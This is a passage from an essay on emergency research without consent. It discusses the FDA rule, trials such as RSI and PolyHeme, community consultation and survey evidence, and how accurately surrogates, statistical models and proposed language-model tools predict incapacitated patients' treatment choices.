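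**No practicable alternative.** Researchers can use the waiver only if they couldn't carry out the trial without it, not just to save money or effort. FDA would accept that a trial is impracticable without the waiver if enrolling only consenting patients would bias the results or cause undue delay. For instance, patients whose relatives are at the bedside may differ from those an ambulance crew finds alone.

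Investigators must use scientific evidence to define a time window within which treatment can still work. They must commit to trying to reach a representative within that window and, if feasible, asking for consent, and they must report these efforts to the board. Without this condition, a research team could claim that every case was too urgent to contact anyone. If a drug still works an hour after an injury, and the team could reach the patient's wife by phone within ten minutes, it should try to call her. The board must therefore approve a consent form even for a trial that expects to enrol most people without consent. In RSI, staff sought written consent beforehand whenever they could.

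### Protections that replace a signature

Consent normally lets a patient spot risks that worry her and walk away. The remaining conditions give some of that work to other people.

Researchers must first consult representatives of the communities from which the patients will come, because a board with medical expertise might still miss a local objection. The RSI team consulted them through surveys and meetings. This consultation does not count as permission, since the people consulted have no authority to consent for future patients.

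The team must also publicise the trial, its risks and its expected benefits before it begins. In RSI, social media advertisements got about 1.2 million views and linked to a website that told people how to request an opt-out bracelet, which would show their objection if they were unconscious. But at the five hospitals that reported clicks, only about 1.4% of views led to a click. Most people probably never learned that there was anything to refuse, so it would be far-fetched to say that everyone without a bracelet had tacitly consented.

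After the trial, researchers must publish the results and the participants' demographics. Otherwise a company could withhold a bad result, and another team might enrol more unconscious patients to answer the same question. The demographics also show whether the burden fell mainly on one group.

An independent committee must monitor the data during the trial, because investigators may be too attached to their theory to notice that the treatment is hurting people. The RSI committee examined the results in January 2025, after 1,182 patients had joined. The plan allowed stopping early if the difference in deaths was so large that, if the drugs were equally deadly, it would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The committee recommended continuing the trial.

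If the team can't get consent and no representative is available, it must try, where feasible, to reach another family member within the time window and ask whether they object. This gives a sister at the patient's bedside, for example, a chance to object even if state law gives her no power to consent.

Some patients are drowsy or frightened but can still take some part in the decision. The FDA said in 1996 that if there is time to explain only the basic risks and benefits, the team should explain them and leave out anyone who objects. *Emergency Care Research and Exception from Informed Consent* notes that most experience with the rule comes from conditions such as cardiac arrest, in which no patient can consent, and that cases in which patients can take some part still raise important questions.

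Finally, the team must tell the patient about the trial as soon as feasible, or tell a representative or relative if she is still incapacitated. It must explain that she can leave without losing any care she is entitled to. If she dies first, the team should inform her family where feasible. This prevents families from being left uninformed, as the widow in *Elberte v. Latvia* was.

Two procedural rules guard against a lenient board. The FDA must review every such trial separately, even when the drug is already on the market. If a board rejects a trial, the sponsor must send the board's reasons to the FDA and to other boards considering the same or a very similar trial. Without this second rule, a sponsor could keep applying until a board approved the trial.

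### What the rule leaves out

None of these conditions requires anyone to find that the patient would have agreed. The emergency exception for ordinary treatment, as the Ontario court stated it in *Malette v. Shulman*, does require this, along with incapacity and urgency. The American research rule has counterparts only to the last two. When a relative is given the chance to object, the investigator asks for the relative's own view and doesn't have to ask whether the patient would object.

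FDA knew that relying on the patient's likely agreement would be difficult. Its 1995 proposal quoted a presidential commission's 1983 statement that doctors may assume an emergency patient would consent to standard life-saving care, but that it was "not so clear" whether they may assume consent to research. Someone who would accept a breathing tube might still dislike having her drug chosen at random.

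The Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides health care to Native Americans, told FDA that researchers may fail to get a family's consent because the family has no telephone or because it distrusts research and says no. The agency thought a waiver could be appropriate in the first case but not in the second, where it would put more people in trials against their will in communities with more refusers. FDA agreed that these were separate problems and said it would not consider a rule that allowed a waiver where people would refuse if asked, since that "would violate ethical principles".

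So FDA thought that a predicted no should count against a trial, although it did not treat a predicted yes as permission. The rule's text protects refusers less firmly than this suggests. Some commenters wanted an explicit ban on enrolling anyone who researchers know, or should know, did not want the type of treatment under study. FDA decided this was unnecessary. It encouraged bracelets and checks of medical records, but accepted that there would sometimes be no time to search. Protection for a patient with a card like Georgette Malette's would therefore depend on the research team finding the card, and on state law, which the rule leaves in force.

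### What justifies enrolment

FDA's official justification for enrolling patients without consent is the prospect of benefit to them. This works well when a trial adds a promising treatment to ordinary care. Suppose doctors expect a new drug to cut the risk of death from 30% to 26%. A patient with an even chance of getting it has an expected risk of 28%, two points lower than if she had stayed out of the trial. But if a trial compares two treatments and doctors have no idea which is better, a patient's expected gain from enrolling is zero.

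FDA has to find a position between these cases. It expects a trial to begin in "clinical equipoise", which it says exists when at least a reasonable minority of medical professionals think the experimental treatment is as good as the standard one or better. It also wants the new treatment to be promising. A trial can meet both conditions, because a doctor can be hopeful about a drug and still know that many promising ideas fail.

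The RSI trial is an awkward case for the argument from benefit. *Exception from Informed Consent and Waiver of Informed Consent* describes the rule as well suited to trials of new drugs and devices, but most RSI patients would have received one of the same two familiar drugs anyway. The investigators hoped that ketamine would save lives. In Casey, Seitz and colleagues (2025), *Ketamine or Etomidate for Tracheal Intubation of Critically Ill Adults*, 28.1% of the ketamine group and 29.1% of the etomidate group died in hospital within 28 days, a difference that could easily be chance. Dangerously low blood pressure or a related emergency during the procedure was more common with ketamine (22.1%) than with etomidate (17.0%). Nobody could have known these results beforehand, and they should help later patients. But at the start, the most anyone could honestly have told a patient was that joining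 would probably make her no worse off.

Likely benefit to patients isn't enough to justify enrolling them without consent under the rule, either. One commenter argued that if benefit justifies enrolment, then patients who can't consent should have access to a promising treatment even when researchers could run the trial without them. FDA replied that nobody has a right to join a trial, and that researchers should use consenting patients when they reasonably can. This reply makes sense if there is something morally bad about enrolling someone without consent, even when it is likely to help her.

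A second possible justification is the good of future patients. The FDA accepted that society gains from these trials but denied that this was the basis for the exception. That denial is hard to accept completely, because the rule requires valid scientific evidence and published results, neither of which helps the enrolled patient. If that patient's benefit were all that mattered, doctors could give the promising drug to everyone. It seems more accurate to say that the needs of future patients are the reason to run the trial, and that the benefit condition limits what researchers may do to present patients for that purpose.

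Today's patient benefits from trials on earlier patients, so she has a good reason to want such trials to exist. But she has never agreed to take a turn as a participant. The argument that enrolling her is fair because she would have agreed to this exchange faces Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts.

FDA made a different argument about fairness in who gets into trials. Researchers had found it easier to obtain consent from the families of white and better-off patients, so requiring a representative's consent could exclude other patients. This argument supports a waiver when researchers can't reach a family because it has no telephone but, as the Indian Health Service pointed out, not when the family can be reached by telephone and would refuse.

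The third candidate is hypothetical consent. One commenter thought it was implicit in FDA's proposal, on the assumption that most patients would choose a chance of a promising treatment over a standard one that often fails. That may well be true, and it would make these trials less troubling. But a forecast about most patients is little guide to what someone would choose if she distrusts medical research because of what researchers once did to her community. On Enoch's view, enrolling her could be worse than enrolling someone who would refuse only because she hates needles. The forecast is weakest for a trial like RSI, which offers the patient so little in return.

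In 2010, the bioethicists Largent, Wendler and Emanuel proposed a "consent substitute" model for such research, as the University of Lincoln's *Do National and International Ethics Documents Accord With the Consent Substitute Model* (2021) notes. *Navigating ethical challenges of conducting randomized clinical trials on COVID-19* lists its five conditions. The research must address the patient's urgent medical needs. Its balance of risk and benefit must be at least as good as that of the alternatives. There must be no evidence or compelling reason to think that taking part conflicts with her preferences, interests or values. Any procedures that can't benefit her must add no more than minimal risk. Researchers must seek consent for whatever comes next as soon as they can. The American text lacks the third condition, but even this model doesn't require researchers to show that the patient would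 consent. It lets them go ahead if there is no evidence of a conflict, much as presumed consent does.

### Asking afterwards

European law kept the practice that FDA rejected in 1993, but with stricter limits. Article 35 of the European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation lets researchers enrol a patient in a sudden emergency and seek consent afterwards. As in the United States, there must be scientific grounds to expect a direct benefit, and no time to get consent from the patient or her representative. The main differences are these:

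| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Reasonable, given the condition and standard care | Minimal compared with standard care |
| Earlier objections | No explicit ban on enrolling someone who objected | Investigator must certify that they know of none |
| Community consultation | Required | Not required by Article 35 |
| Once someone can answer | Notice and a right to leave | Consent needed to continue |
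| Data already collected | Stay in the trial | Person who refuses consent may object to their use |

In the United States, a patient who hears about the trial and says nothing stays in it, although some institutions, such as UCSF, ask researchers to get a signed agreement to continue. In Europe, researchers need agreement to keep the patient in the trial. This gives the patient more control from that point on, but in an emergency the patient may already have received the whole treatment in the first dose.

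FDA keeps data from people who leave a study because it needs all the evidence to judge whether a product is safe. If patients harmed by a drug were more likely to withdraw their data, the drug would look safer than it was. But people who never agreed to join have a stronger claim to withdraw all their data than people who agreed and later changed their minds.

According to *Involving adults who lack capacity in research*, researchers in the United Kingdom once relied on the doctrine of necessity or on a relative's "proxy" consent, neither of which had a basis in law. Regulations on drug trials then set out who could decide. If no relative was available, the patient's doctor or someone nominated by the health service could consent as her legal representative, provided they had no connection with the trial. *Ethical considerations in prehospital ambulance based research* reports that several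 experts interviewed about giving paramedics this role questioned whether they would be independent enough. Under the regulations, a representative's consent should reflect the patient's "presumed will", which is closer to hypothetical consent than anything in the American rule. But a 2006 amendment allowed urgent treatment to begin before anyone had consented or estimated the patient's will, if an ethics committee had approved the procedure.

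The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement of research ethics revised in 2024, sets similar conditions. Research on unconscious patients may start without consent if no representative is available, the study can't wait, and an ethics committee has approved it. The condition that prevents the patients from consenting must also be a necessary feature of the group under study. Researchers must get consent to continue as soon as they can, either from a representative or from the patient if she recovers capacity.

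Deferred consent works least well in the deadliest emergencies, because many patients die before anyone can ask them. More than a quarter of the RSI patients died in hospital within 28 days. When a patient dies before being asked, researchers must either ask a grieving relative or do without consent. Dutch researchers used both deferred and waived consent in a trial called INCEPTION. In *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent*, Eussen, van de Koolwijk and colleagues found that patients and relatives, including bereaved ones, generally approved.

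## What community consultation finds out, and what enrolled patients say

The INCEPTION researchers asked patients and relatives for their views after the emergency. The American rule also requires researchers to consult the communities from which the patients will come before the study begins. The answers help show whether people would agree to emergency research, although none comes from a patient at the moment of enrolment.

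### Consultation is not consent

According to FDA's guidance for review boards, updated in 2013, researchers have to consult both the community around the hospital and the people most likely to become patients, such as teenage boys if the trial concerns injuries from car crashes. The researchers explain the trial and its risks, say plainly that they won't ask most patients for consent, and hear what people think before the board decides whether to approve the trial. FDA hopes this will show respect for the people at risk and bring out concerns that the board would otherwise miss.

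FDA denies that a community can consent to research. A pastor or a tribal leader may speak up for local people but can't consent on their behalf. Some institutions blur this distinction. Michigan State University's *Special Considerations* (2006) summarizes the FDA rule with the words "in essence the community 'consents'". The university itself bans emergency research unless the patient or a representative agrees, so it doesn't rely on community consent.

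A review board must consider objections but doesn't have to follow them. If the board approves a trial that part of the community opposes, FDA expects it to record the opposition in its minutes and give its reasons. The board may also narrow the trial, for example by leaving out a religious group that objects, as long as staff have some way to recognise its members. If the objections are strong enough, the board may keep the trial out of that community. FDA has not said how much support is enough, so two boards could see the same survey and reach opposite decisions.

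Consultation can improve a trial even when nobody wants to stop it. For the RSI trial of two sedatives, Lewis and colleagues held one small session with Black and African American participants, who brought up the history of research misconduct and asked the team to be open and work to earn trust. The team used comments from such sessions to rewrite documents for patients and retrain the staff who would approach them. The team didn't count the changes, so it is hard to say how much the consultation altered.

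People who have been through such a trial seem to value this sort of advice more than a public vote. In *Patient and Surrogate Views of Community Consultation for Emergency Research*, 90% of enrolled patients and relatives thought consultation was valuable. When asked whom researchers should consult, 43% named the medical community, 41% named people with a connection to the condition, and only 5% named the general public.

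### Finding people to ask

Researchers struggle to get people to come to a meeting about a medical emergency they don't expect to have. In Relias Media's *Eye of the needle*, Tom Aufderheide, an emergency doctor in Milwaukee, said his team spent six months inviting people to town hall meetings. 2,000 people promised to attend, but only about 150 came. The few who do come may have unusually strong views. FDA also warns boards that an empty hall doesn't mean nobody objects.

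Focus groups of 10 to 15 people work well when researchers know where to find likely patients. For a trial on seizures, for example, they can invite people who have had seizures and their families. Researchers have no similar way to find people who will later be shot, so for trials on gunshot wounds they often hire a firm to dial random telephone numbers, describe the study for 10 to 15 minutes and ask questions. These surveys typically reach 500 or more residents, including many who would never come to a meeting.

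The RSI team invited more than 200 local groups to its events. Nine town halls drew 156 people, and the team paid another 82 to advise it in nine small discussions. Most of the opinions it collected came from 789 patients and relatives in hospital waiting rooms. It used social media advertisements mainly to inform people rather than to collect their opinions. In the waiting rooms, about 96% of people agreed that the trial was important, and 92% "agreed with or were indifferent to" running it without consent. The 92% figure is weaker evidence of support than it appears, because it includes people who didn't care either way and the trial's own staff conducted the interviews face to face.

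The method of consultation can also change the answer. In *Consulting Communities When Patients Cannot Consent*, Dickert, Mah and colleagues (2014) surveyed 2,612 people whom researchers had consulted about a brain-injury trial at 12 American centres. People who had taken part in a discussion were more willing to join the trial, and understood it better, than people who had only filled in a survey. Perhaps the discussion cleared up misunderstandings, or perhaps willing people are more likely to attend discussions. Either way, a researcher can make a high approval rate more likely by choosing how to consult people, much as someone relying on hypothetical consent can make approval more likely by choosing the imagined conditions.

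### What people say beforehand

*Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) compiles survey answers from 42,448 people about 27 trials, found in almost 16,000 pages of FDA files. Researchers reached some of these people through random telephone calls and others through convenience sampling, which means asking whoever is easy to reach, for instance at a community fair. The table gives the share who approved and the number who answered each question.

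| Question | Random telephone surveys | Convenience samples | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| May this trial take place in your community? | 80.6% of 5,205 | 89.9% of 9,062 | 86.5% |
| Would you accept being enrolled? | 70.0% of 13,994 | 74.9% of 20,677 | 73.0% |
| Would you accept a relative being enrolled? | 73.3% of 2,317 | 65.9% of 4,111 | 68.6% |
| Do you approve of enrolment without consent in principle? | 68.2% of 5,386 | 53.8% of 11,609 | 58.4% |

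Support for holding a trial nearby is clearly higher than willingness to be in it. Fehr, Pentz and Dickert (2015), in *Learning From Experience*, had found the same pattern in a smaller review of nine trials. A board that asks only whether a trial may go ahead locally will therefore overestimate how many patients would have agreed to take part themselves. About 16% rejected their own enrolment, and another 11% were neutral or gave no answer.

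The low support for the principle is harder to explain. Some researchers suggest that people are reluctant to decide for others, but as Feldman and colleagues point out, someone who lets a trial into the community is also deciding for others. Perhaps people asked about a particular trial think of a treatment that might save them, while people asked about the principle think of the missing consent. The comparison is also rough, because different trials asked different questions, so the rows describe different people.

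The wording of the question varied even within a row. Some surveys asked people whether they would "want" to be in the study, and others whether they would "be okay with being included". Many people would be okay with something they don't want. Some trials also worded the question differently between hospitals.

Neither way of finding people reliably produces more approval. Convenience samples were more favourable to a trial in the community and to personal enrolment, but less favourable on the other two questions, including a relative's enrolment. After Feldman and colleagues adjusted for the race and sex of the people in each survey, however, convenience samples were more likely to accept a relative's enrolment. Convenience samples also include everything from a long discussion at a small meeting to a few minutes at a fair, so their average doesn't show the effect of any one method.

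A bigger problem is that the surveys underrepresented African Americans and men compared with the patients the trials later enrolled. Where researchers had recorded race, African Americans were 29.3% of patients at American sites but only 16.7% of American survey respondents. Men were 65.6% of patients and 42.9% of respondents. Surveys with a larger share of African American respondents also found less support for enrolment without consent. For every ten-percentage-point increase in that share, the odds of approving the principle fell by about 30%, which would lower a 70% approval rate to about 62%. Approval of personal enrolment fell more clearly as the share of men rose.

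These are comparisons between groups, so they can't show how any individual answered. But they suggest that a survey whose respondents matched the trial's actual patients would often find less approval than the published figures. Researchers could correct for some of this by giving more weight to the answers of people who resemble likely patients. When they adjusted for sex, they weighted the answers to match the general population instead, and none adjusted for race.

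### Asking the people who were enrolled

Neal Dickert, a cardiologist and ethicist at Emory University, and his colleagues interviewed 24 patients and 37 relatives from RAMPART, a trial of two ways of treating prolonged seizures before the patient reaches hospital. Emory Health Sciences' *Exception from informed consent* reports that 73% of them accepted the enrolment without consent, 10% were neutral and 17% found it unacceptable. Some objected to their own enrolment but thought the study was fine in general, and others thought the reverse. Many didn't realise that treatments had been assigned at random, so some may have approved of a trial they misunderstood.

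The team then interviewed 85 patients and relatives from ProTECT, a trial of the hormone progesterone for brain injury. *Patients' perspectives of enrollment in research without consent* (Dickert, Scicluna and colleagues, 2015) reports that 78% accepted their own inclusion without consent and 72% accepted the practice for the trial in general. Only two people clearly rejected both. About a quarter had concerns about the lack of consent, the most common worry.

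In a later seizure trial, researchers gave a larger group of patients and relatives a ten-question paper survey. According to *Patient and surrogate postenrollment perspectives*, 10% of the 317 respondents disagreed that they were glad to have been included, but 27% disagreed with enrolment without prior consent. So at least 17% disliked the lack of consent but were glad or neutral about being in the trial. They resemble the colleague who would happily lend his book but resents someone borrowing it without asking. In Enoch's terms, they may have had a complaint about sovereignty but none about nonalienation.

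The fourth American study followed PAMPer, a trial of giving plasma, the liquid part of blood, to badly bleeding patients in medical aircraft. Campwala, Guyette and colleagues (2020), in *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*, conducted 93 telephone interviews with patients and relatives from the Pittsburgh site. Of those interviewed, 90% were glad about the enrolment and 88% accepted that it had happened without consent.

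| Trial | Emergency | People who answered | Accepted enrolment of self or relative without consent | Objected to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMPART | Seizures | 61 | 73% | 17% |
| ProTECT | Brain injury | 85 | 78% | Not given |
| Later seizure trial | Seizures | 317 | Not given | 27% |
| PAMPer | Severe bleeding | 93 | 88% | Not given |
| INCEPTION | Cardiac arrest | 32 | 81% | 9% |

The INCEPTION figures, from Eussen and colleagues, combine deferred and waived consent. For deferred consent alone, *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting* reports acceptance of 50% to 95.6% in studies that found generally positive views, and suggests that the wording of the question may explain the range. Three other studies, all of patients with heart attacks or strokes, found negative views. In most of these studies, most people approved, but a substantial minority didn't.

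There is too little evidence on differences by race. In ProTECT, six of the 11 Black respondents (55%) accepted their own enrolment, compared with 83% of white respondents. One different answer would have moved the figure for Black respondents by nine points. The PAMPer interviews included only one Black person. This lack of evidence is serious because many of the patients in these trials are Black and the surveys done beforehand show signs of the same difference.

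### The people who did not answer

The 88% approval in PAMPer comes from the people researchers could find who were willing to talk. Of the 169 patients enrolled in Pittsburgh, 41 had died before the survey. Among those with working contact details, 26% of living patients and 44% of relatives responded. The interviews covered 70 of the 169 enrolments.

People who were angry about the trial may have been more likely to refuse an interview, though some who refused found the death too painful to discuss. The true approval rate would be about 37% if everyone in the missing 99 cases objected, and about 95% if they all approved. Neither extreme is likely, but the interviews can't show where the true rate falls between them.

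Patients who died can't be interviewed, and they include any whom the trial harmed most. Relatives can speak for them. In PAMPer, the relatives of patients who had died gave much the same answers as other respondents, but there were only nine of them. In INCEPTION, bereaved people were no more critical than survivors, but that sample was also small. These results are mildly reassuring, although a relative's approval doesn't show that the patient would have approved.

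Hindsight affects approval. The PAMPer interviewer first asked people for their views without mentioning how the trial had turned out, and 88% approved of their own or their relative's enrolment without consent. Approval rose to 95% after the interviewer told them that plasma had reduced deaths, and fell to 80% when the interviewer asked them to imagine that it had made no difference or done harm. A person deciding whether to join couldn't have known the result, so at least some of the approval reflects relief at it. Asking the same question three times in one call may have exaggerated the shift by inviting people to change their answers.

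Enrolled patients also tend to be more accepting than people consulted beforehand. Trauma System News' *What do patients think about being enrolled in trauma research* (2015) compares the 78% in ProTECT with the 70% of people consulted about RAMPART who said they would take part. An optimist could conclude that consultation underestimates support because healthy people worry about things that don't bother patients.

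The consultation for ProTECT provides some evidence against this. *Does experience matter* found that people with a brain-injured relative or other loved one were more willing to be enrolled, but that people who had had such an injury themselves did not clearly differ from anyone else. If living through the injury changes people's minds only slightly, gratitude, hindsight and missing objectors may explain much of the gap. The 70% and the 78% also come from different trials, so the gap may not mean much.

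### PolyHeme

The most controversial American trial under the rule tested PolyHeme, an oxygen-carrying fluid that the Illinois company Northfield Laboratories made from expired human blood. Ambulances usually carry salt solution, which replaces lost volume but carries no oxygen. Ambulances could also carry PolyHeme, which suited patients of any blood type, CBS News reported. The FDA approved the trial in March 2003, according to The Scientist's *Controversial blood trial continues*.

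The hospitals consulted a good deal. In Denver, researchers held several community meetings with slides and surveys, advertised in English and Spanish, and got coverage on local television. According to Relias Media's *You can't do emergency research in a vacuum*, they offered a "no participation" bracelet to anyone who asked. In North Carolina, Duke Health's *PolyHeme Trial to Begin Monday at Duke University Hospital* reported that most people at its public meetings had approved. Anyone in the area who wanted a bracelet had to write a letter. The FDA files hold 2,993 survey responses about PolyHeme, compared with an average of 1,781 for trials that filed any responses.

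Ambulance crews treated patients whose blood pressure had dropped dangerously from bleeding. Researchers randomly assigned 350 of them to PolyHeme and 364 to standard care, at 32 sites in 19 states, according to Duke Health. In hospital, doctors gave the standard group donated blood as needed. The other group stayed on PolyHeme for up to 12 hours, and doctors could give them donated blood only after using six units of PolyHeme.

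This second stage is hard to reconcile with the rule. Researchers could reasonably call the available treatment unsatisfactory in the ambulance, where the only alternative was salt solution, but at the hospital the alternative was blood. Twelve hours also gave staff much more time to find a relative, so urgency was a weaker excuse for not asking. Stonecipher (2007), in *Waiver of Consent in Medical Procedure Research*, noted that many people had criticised the design.

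The company chose the 12 hours to imitate places where no blood is available, such as a battlefield or a remote rural area. But the review *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carrier* points out that half the patients reached hospital within 26 minutes. Doctors were withholding blood from people in well-supplied trauma centres to learn how to treat people elsewhere. This may be useful to know, but it is a poor fit for a rule that FDA justified by the benefit to the enrolled patient. The design also made one result almost meaningless. Patients on PolyHeme went an average of 14.1 hours before receiving donated blood, compared with 1.5 hours for the others, but the protocol caused much of the delay.

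Critics also attacked the consultation. Bioethics Today's *A Bloody Mess* said the community had been "caught off guard". BioEdge's *TRAUMA TRIALS STIR CONTROVERSY* reported complaints that few people knew about the trial, that it took place mostly in poor towns with ethnic minorities, and that the company had not disclosed an earlier study in which some patients apparently had heart attacks. If the company did not disclose that study, people at the meetings approved the trial without hearing about one of its most important risks. Relias Media's *No-consent study raises concern over patient rights* says that FDA later reviewed its whole programme of emergency research without consent.

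The trial had ended by early 2007 with disappointing preliminary results, though Northfield's chief executive, Steven Gould, maintained that the data could be interpreted differently. The company had needed to show that PolyHeme did not increase deaths within 30 days by more than a set margin, and it failed. The 2023 review *Hemoglobin-Based Oxygen Carriers* reports that FDA refused to approve PolyHeme in May 2009 and that Northfield filed for bankruptcy.

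Whether a trial is ethical doesn't depend on whether the product works, since the trial is run to find that out. The hospital stage would have been just as questionable if PolyHeme had succeeded. More meetings couldn't have fixed the problem, because a majority at a Durham meeting can't exempt a trial from the federal conditions. Members of the public can say which risks they would accept, but FDA and the review boards were responsible for checking whether blood was a satisfactory alternative.

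After the controversy, Triner and colleagues surveyed emergency department patients who had not been in such a trial. *Survey offers insight into informed consent* reports that about 80% agreed such studies need to be done, but only about a third would take part themselves or let a relative do so. In the FDA files, more than twice that share (73%) accepted personal enrolment. Bad publicity may have contributed to the difference, but the survey also asked about patients and relatives together, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

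### Who wears the bracelet

FDA doesn't require researchers to offer a way to opt out. It leaves the decision to review boards, though it encourages them to help people avoid research they would object to. A bracelet or wallet card is the usual method. If a trial offers one, FDA advises training ambulance crews and emergency staff to look for it before they give the experimental treatment.

The PAMPer trial offered opt-out bracelets to anyone who telephoned or emailed. None of the 93 people interviewed remembered hearing about the trial beforehand or knowing they could opt out. Some may have forgotten, because the typical interview took place three and a half years after the accident and almost half didn't recall the enrolment. But if the publicity had reached most of the community, a few would probably have remembered it. When the interviewer explained the bracelets, 8.6% said they would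 have opted out.

Because so few people know about opt-out bracelets, a low number of requests for them is weak evidence of approval. *Feasibility and experience of using exception from informed consent* reports that nobody opted out of a 50-patient trial of oestrogen for severe bleeding, and treats the consultation as a success. But the result would have been the same if no one had heard of the trial. The trial has better evidence of approval from its follow-up. Staff informed 47 of the patients or their representatives afterwards, and none refused to continue with it.

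Even people who know about opt-out bracelets may not want one. Dickert's team found little support for them among people from the RAMPART trial. An objector to an emergency trial has to be wearing the bracelet when the emergency happens, whereas an objector to organ donation can register once and forget about it. She may have to wear the bracelet for years to avoid a study that will probably never involve her. That is a considerable burden, and tacit consent requires that objecting be fairly easy, as well as that people know their silence will count.

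Not wearing a bracelet is also weak evidence of what a patient would want. The PAMPer interviews suggest that 86 in 1,000 people would object. If one objector in 20 wears a bracelet, 82 of the 996 people without one still object, so finding no bracelet lowers the chance that a patient objects only from 8.6% to 8.2%. If nine objectors in ten wore one, the chance would fall to about 1%, and the lack of a bracelet would be good evidence that the patient didn't object. No trial described here came close to that rate, so researchers who treat the lack of a bracelet as agreement are relying almost entirely on their estimate of what most people would say.

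## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose

A research team that finds no bracelet on an unconscious patient knows little more about her wishes than what most people would say. When someone has lost capacity for weeks, or permanently, doctors can usually learn more because they have time to ask her family. In many countries, her surrogate must use *substituted judgment*, which means deciding as she would have decided.

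*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard's factual question, what the patient would choose in these circumstances if she were able to, from its moral claim that her surrogate should choose the same. A computer might help with the factual question, which matters most when there is no clear medical answer, for instance when an operation could prolong a patient's life but leave her unable to speak.

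### How well families guess

Researchers test substituted judgment on people who still have capacity, because an incapacitated patient can't confirm what she would choose. They describe an imaginary situation to the person and, separately, to the relative who would speak for them. In one study, participants imagined that a stroke had left them in a coma on a breathing machine, and that after a few months recovery was unlikely. They said whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped, and their relatives predicted their answers. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the participants' answers.

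In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) point out in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that the two most popular remedies didn't seem to work. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than the legal next of kin, and talking about the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help either. Several studies found that doctors did even worse than surrogates.

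Later figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review that also includes some older studies, gives a median agreement of 71%. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over with what their partners had said. About 27% were wrong about whether their partner would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), and others said they did not know. Yet more than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes about treatment "rather" or "very" well. Those who were confident were right more often, but many were still wrong.

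Percentages like these can overstate surrogates' accuracy, because some questions are easy. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about imaginary strokes. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, the surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so anyone who always guessed yes would have scored 97.5%. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it. Kappa, a statistic that measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.18 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

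The surrogates were also poor at predicting who would join a trial. Forty-three of the 200 patients would have chosen a standard randomised trial over the drug, and surrogates identified only nine of them. For a trial with an adaptive design, agreement was no better than chance. So a relative's answer about emergency research may be very weak evidence of what the patient would have said.

In the Swiss survey, about 95% of respondents said they would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to regain capacity, but only 81% correctly reported their partner's view. A stranger who predicted that everyone would forgo treatment would have been right more often.

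People also change their minds, which limits how accurate any predictor can be. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably.

### One rule for every patient

A computer may be able to predict a patient's choice as well as her spouse can. Shalowitz and colleagues used opinion polls to write a single rule. It predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. On scenarios from the earlier studies, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates were right in 78.4%.

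Both scores are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier and involved familiar situations such as comas. The researchers also had to decide how to apply the rule when a scenario described the odds only in words like "unlikely". Still, the rule did as well as the person who would have spoken for the patient, even though it ignored her age, religion and everything else about her.

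In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler turned this idea into a full proposal for a *patient preference predictor*. As Funer and Hempeler explain in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), the first step would be a large survey asking people which treatments they would want in various situations, and about their background, health, values and experiences. A statistical model would then find which characteristics go with which choices. When a patient lost capacity, the hospital would enter her characteristics into the model and get the probability that she would want a given treatment.

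Shalowitz and colleagues had already given a hypothetical example. Suppose that 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia if they had advanced Alzheimer's disease. They thought this would be strong evidence that a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD would refuse them too. The example shows why the proposal makes some people uneasy, since the man may never have mentioned antibiotics.

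### The first machine-learning predictor

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues reported the first proof of concept. They used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a large European survey of ageing to predict whether each person would want CPR if their heart or breathing stopped. One of their three models used only demographic data, another used information a hospital would probably have in its electronic records, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences. They tested the models on people left out of the training data.

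The best model was 70.6% accurate. All three models did better than the participants' partners, and the best matched or beat the usual estimates of surrogates' accuracy. The result is real but modest. *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences*, which also used Swiss data from the ageing survey, reports that 65.2% of respondents wanted CPR. Always guessing yes would therefore be right about 65 times in 100, and the best model makes five or six more correct predictions per 100.

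The comparison with partners also depends on how one scores those who said they had no idea. Counting them as wrong makes partners look worse, but in a hospital "I don't know" is more useful than a confident mistake, because a surrogate who doesn't know can look for more evidence.

Only 9.3% of the Swiss respondents correctly estimated how likely a 70-year-old is to survive CPR given outside a hospital, and those who overestimated the likelihood were more likely to want CPR. A model trained on such answers may accurately predict what people would say while misinformed. That would be enough if the goal is to predict what the patient would choose if she were conscious, but not if the goal is to predict what she would choose if she were also informed.

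### Tuning a language model on one person

Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a more personal version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They would take a large language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, and train it further on material by or about one patient. This material might include emails, medical records, earlier treatment decisions and interviews. The extra training, called fine-tuning, makes the model more likely to produce similar text. A doctor could then ask the model what this patient would want.

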